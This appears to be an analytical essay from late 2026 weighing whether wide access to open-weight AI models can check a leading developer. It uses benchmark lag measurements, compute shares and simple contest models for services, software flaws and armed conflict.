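Suppose thousands of companies, governments and individuals run good AI models, while one actor has a model a few months ahead of theirs and more computing power to run it on. The world of December 2026 looks a lot like this. A few American companies have the best models, but anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the numbers the model learned in training, and run it without asking permission. We have recent measurements of some of the inputs needed to judge whether the others can keep the leader in check, and we have to make assumptions about the rest.

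### Why spreading AI might keep the balance

Vitalik Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) starts from economies of scale. If an actor with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice as much progress, its lead grows every year. Buterin argues that two things used to keep this from ending in domination. Large organisations waste effort on coordinating themselves, and their knowledge spreads as staff change jobs and competitors take products apart. He thinks both have weakened. Automation lets a large organisation run with fewer people, and a company can now let the public use a product without giving anyone the means to study or change it.

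His remedy is to make diffusion mandatory. Some rules already promote diffusion, such as the European Union's standard charging port, Chinese requirements that foreign firms transfer technology, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests higher taxes on companies that keep their technology proprietary. Since spreading a powerful technology also helps attackers, he would combine these measures with heavy investment in defence.

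The argument applies well to AI because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. It also doesn't require the followers to catch up completely, since any three rivals who fight together have more combined capability than an actor twice as capable as each of them.

### Why it might not

Anyone can copy software for almost nothing, but not chips. If everyone had the same model and one actor had ten times as many chips as anyone else, that actor could run ten times as many copies, all working on one plan. The other actors would have to overcome free riding and bribery to get their copies working together on that scale.

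Mandatory diffusion may also miss a company's best model, because a law can require the company to publish what it sells while the company keeps a better model for its own research. If publication improves the work of the leader and its rivals by the same percentage, the ratio between them doesn't change. And if better AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best models also grows faster, as in Davidson's argument about countries.

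Both arguments are sound within limits, but they make different assumptions about how large the capability gap is, how much it affects the outcome, and how fast rivals copy the leader.

### How large the gap is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, then found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, it was only 64 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a figure measured on a release date understates the usual lag.

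In cybersecurity the gap is wider. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has a separate version for cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open-weight model on that version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, against 171 for the leaders, and warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

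The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real, paid freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Computing power is spread much less evenly than models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In November, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

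| Measure | Ahead | Behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December | Fable 5.2: 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 | 93 days |
| Same, best American open-weight model | Fable 5.2: 368 | Amazon Ergo: 323 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity index, October | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra: 171 | GLM-5.3: 160 | 6–7 months |
| Remote Labor Index, November | Fable 5.2: 41.3% | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra: 21% | 2 to 1 |
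| AI computing power since 2022 | United States: 72% | China: 10% | 7 to 1 |
| One large data centre each | Colossus 2: 100 | Horinger: 7 | 14 to 1 |

In the first two rows, the gap in days is counted from the first closed model that matched the follower's score, not from Fable 5.2.

The true lag of open-weight models is probably longer than three months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even without meaning to. If Kimi's three-month lag doubled in the same way, it would be six months. When researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, leading closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, but open-weight models struggled even with those.

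The lag also fluctuates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1, released the following month, was only 130 days behind. An average over a longer period is safer to use, and Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months for 2026, though its data seem to stop in May.

### How the unit changes the size of the lead

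Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general ECI when it came out, 3% higher than the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2's success rate is almost double GPT-6 Astra's (41% against 21%), while its failure rate is about a quarter lower (59% against 79%). In calendar time, the two models are about two months apart.

All four figures are correct, but the 3% is meaningless because an ECI score, like a chess rating, has an arbitrary zero. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The two-to-one ratio is more useful because it compares amounts of acceptable work, which has value to a client. But the ratio depends on which projects are in the index. If they were all easy, both models would score above 90% and the lead would look tiny.

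A single test can reverse the ranking of AI models. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding real flaws in software, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Different test results can therefore support the claim that GLM-5.3 is ahead of those closed models or the claim that it is half a year behind the frontier.

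We can convert a lead in computing power into a lead in time if we know how fast computing power grows. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total grows at that rate too, a seven-to-one lead equals a little over two years, and a 14-to-one lead equals almost three. A three-month lead equals only about 26% more computing power. So an American leader could be three months ahead in the quality of its models and two years ahead in how many copies it can run.

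That comparison is between countries, but the American chips belong to several competing companies. A company with a quarter of them would have 18% of the world's AI computing power, which is less than twice China's total. Everyone else combined would have more than four times as much as the company.

Another mistake is to confuse certainty about who is ahead with the size of the lead. Epoch AI's method gives a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but their scores are only three points apart. The 99% means the lead is almost certainly real, not that Astra would win 99 contests out of 100.

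### Three contests

The table applies the bracketing procedure, which tests a verdict at low, middle and high decisiveness. Every value marked (A) is an assumption.

In the services contest, ten companies sell the work of AI agents and split the revenue according to the ratio form. The leader's agents perform like Fable 5.2, and the other nine companies' agents perform like GPT-6 Astra. This assumption overstates the performance of any rival that uses an open-weight model.

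In the contest over software flaws, the leader defends a program with 20 serious flaws against an attacker who uses GLM-5.3. The leader has to find each flaw before the attacker does. The difference form suits this case because the capabilities are expressed as ratings.

The armed conflict is between two states whose forces are equal except for their AI. Systems that depend on AI make up 30% of each side's strength. The leader's are twice as effective, so its total strength is 70 + 60 = 130, against the other state's 100. I took the factor of two from the Remote Labor Index because I had nothing better. The leader attacks, and the defender's multiplier is 2.

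| | Services | Software flaws | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 41.3 | 171 | 130 (A) |
| Rival's capability | 21, nine rivals (A) | 160 | 100 × 2 (A) |
| Leader must | Take half the revenue (A) | Find all 20 flaws first (A), 75% of the time (A) | Win 75% of the time (A) |
| Result, low decisiveness | 18% (m = 1, A) | 0.01% (k = 0.05, A) | 43% (m = 0.7, A) |
| Result, middle | 46% (m = 3, A) | 0.3% (k = 0.1, A) | 19% (m = 3.42, A) |
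| Result, high | 77% (m = 5, A) | 12% (k = 0.2, A) | 10% (m = 5, A) |
| Arithmetic for the middle | 1.97³ / (1.97³ + 9) | (1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × 11)))²⁰ | 130^3.42 / (130^3.42 + 200^3.42) |
| Decisiveness needed | m = 3.2 | k = 0.38 | No value is enough |
| Verdict | Depends on m | No | No |

Hwang estimated the values of 0.7 and 3.42 from old battles, and applying them to forces with AI is an assumption. In that column the leader does worse as decisiveness rises, because the defender is effectively the stronger side.

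In all three contests, the crowd's effective capability also depends on how well it organises, so ten rivals who each commit a fifth of their strength count as two. A model that people rent from the leader counts as the leader's in any contest against the leader, because the leader can cut off their access.

### Selling services

In services, the conclusion changes at an m of about 3.2. Since m measures how strongly customers react to quality, m depends a lot on whether they can check the work. A client who can tell good work from bad can order the same job twice. If each attempt succeeds 21% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of the two succeeds 38% of the time, which is nearly the leader's success rate on a single attempt.

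This pays if the weaker model costs half as much, as some do. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Kimi at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text, with a score of 55 against Claude's 58 on another Artificial Analysis index. The saving on a finished project may differ, since one model may need more words or more attempts. The value of m is probably well below 3 where work is easy to check, and may be well above 3 where a mistake is expensive. The market shares of 2026 fit this loosely, with firms spreading their business more widely than consumers do.

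The calculation also assumes that all the sellers compete for the same jobs. The newsletter Interconnects AI argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models permanently catching up. If the leader completes a new kind of project 20% of the time and its rivals each manage only 2%, the leader takes just over half the revenue even at m = 1. It loses this advantage once the rivals learn to do the same job, but by then it may have moved on to the next one.

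Limited capacity has the opposite effect. A leader with a fifth of the world's AI chips can't do half of the world's AI work if that work needs all the chips. Earning half the revenue is also not the same as having control, and it matters mainly because the leader can use the money to buy more chips.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

A defender that must find all 20 flaws first fails with any lead in the assumed range. The number of flaws matters more than the lead. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 found 1,097 flaws of medium to high severity in 269 projects, or about four per project. With four flaws instead of 20, the leader's chance of finding them all first rises to 66% at high decisiveness, still short of 75%. With two flaws, it would be 81%.

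If the leader attacks a program that others defend with GLM-5.3, it needs only one flaw that the defenders haven't found first. With 20 flaws in the program, the leader almost certainly gets in, but even with no lead it would get in more than 99.9% of the time. The lead makes little difference when software has many flaws, because both sides can break in. It begins to matter when few flaws are left. If there is only one, the leader finds it first 63%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on k.

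Security fixes can also help attackers who are behind. In Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, GLM-5.3 used fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome, though a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. Such help is empowerment in Sorokin and Matros's sense, because each flaw the leader fixes in public gives an attacker with a weaker model more to work with.

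This verdict therefore depends most on the time between publishing a fix and installing it. The slow installation of the PHP fixes also supports this. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious disclosures in October and a growing effort to patch the internet, and expects the number of known flaws to take a long time to level off.

A lead can still help the defence if the leader shares it selectively. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders before attackers had anything similar, and that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. This is good evidence that a head start of a few months can help defenders. It is also an awkward case for Buterin, because immediate mandatory diffusion would have removed the head start.

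### Armed conflict

Against a prepared defender, a leader with 130 units is unlikely to win at any level of decisiveness. If attack and defence were equally easy, its chance of winning would be 55%, 71% or 79%, depending on decisiveness, and the conclusion would change at a decisiveness (m) of 4.2.

The result depends most on how the AI lead affects physical forces. If computing power limited the number of autonomous weapons each side could run, the relevant gap might be seven to one instead of two to one. With 72% against 10%, the leader's AI-dependent systems would be worth 216 units instead of 60, and its total would be 286. The leader would then win 77% of the time against the same defender at m = 3.42, which would change the conclusion. But a country with more chips doesn't necessarily have more airframes, fuel or ammunition.

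A private AI developer would still have little chance in a war, because without an army it has almost no capability in this contest until some state adopts its model. A rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons could also deter an attack that would otherwise defeat it.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Raschka points out that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. The delay before public release can be short, as when Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. It can also be much longer, and outsiders usually can't tell how long it is. As a rough allowance, suppose the leader's private model is three months ahead of its public one.

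A private model helps the leader find software flaws as soon as the leader uses it. The best closed models rose from 157 on the cybersecurity index in March to 171 by October, so three more months might add about seven points to the lead. Widening the gap from 11 points to 18 raises the leader's chance of finding all 20 flaws first to 58% at high decisiveness, which does not change the conclusion.

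The leader can't win customers with a model it doesn't sell, but it could use that model to do projects itself. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. If the odds of success keep growing as fast as they have since then, three more months would raise the leader's score from 41% to about 60% and its share of revenue at m = 3 from 46% to 72%. The conclusion about services is therefore sensitive to private models.

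In a war, three extra months would probably matter less, since armies take years to build new technology into their weapons and training.

### Whether the lead is growing

The measured lead could soon grow. Staff from the evaluation organisation METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and examined its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear specifications. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

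The estimate is less firm than that interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

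A company that doubles its pace doesn't necessarily pull away, because its rivals may have sped up too. METR examined only Anthropic. If an old-pace month is the progress Anthropic used to make in a month, it now makes 1.9 of them each month. About 0.7 of that comes from AI help, if the 80% figure is right. If its rivals get half as much help from AI and match it in everything else, they make about 1.5 old-pace months of progress each month and fall behind by a little over four a year. If they copy nothing from Anthropic, a lag of three calendar months would grow to about five after a year. With the same AI help as Anthropic, they would stay three months behind.

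So far copying seems to have kept up. The models in Raschka's comparison, released between 2024 and December 2026, were 71, 130, 95, 175 and 64 days behind at release, with no clear trend. If followers had stopped advancing, they would by now be more than two years behind. According to Fasano and colleagues, Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and five months later anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

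But the gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months is steady, because each month contains more progress than the last. In terms of the threshold m(1 − d) < 1, copying has held the lead steady in time but may not have shrunk it in the units that decide a contest. The next table shows how the three contests would change if the pace doubled once more and the lag in months stayed the same, assuming that this would double the gap in index points and square the ratios. Decisiveness stays at its middle value.

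| Contest | Gap now | Gap doubled (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Services: leader's share of revenue | 46% | 87% |
| Flaws: chance of finding all 20 first | 0.3% | 12% |
| Armed conflict: chance that the attack succeeds | 19% | 46% |

Only the conclusion about services changes. For the attack to succeed 75% of the time, the leader's army would also need to depend more on AI. If AI systems made up 60% of both sides' strength instead of 30%, the attack would succeed 76% of the time.

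Observers disagree about how soon another doubling might come. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a self-sustaining loop, less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the models that Epoch AI researchers tested in October still fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which make up much of research. Fable 5.2 has since scored above the earlier trend on the general index, but that is only one data point.

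Outsiders might notice a change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. A four-month gap between a development and its publication is longer than the lag Raschka measured, so anyone who relies on public comparisons could see a steady three-month lag while the leader's private lead was already growing.

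A gap in computing power is harder to close than a gap in models. A follower can download a better model in an afternoon, but a country with a tenth of the chips needs years to build or buy more, and its suppliers may refuse to sell. If services revenue pays for those chips, the services verdict affects the other two. A three-month lead in models could become a lasting lead in hardware if the leader takes most of the revenue for several years, but not if its customers switch as soon as a cheaper model is good enough.
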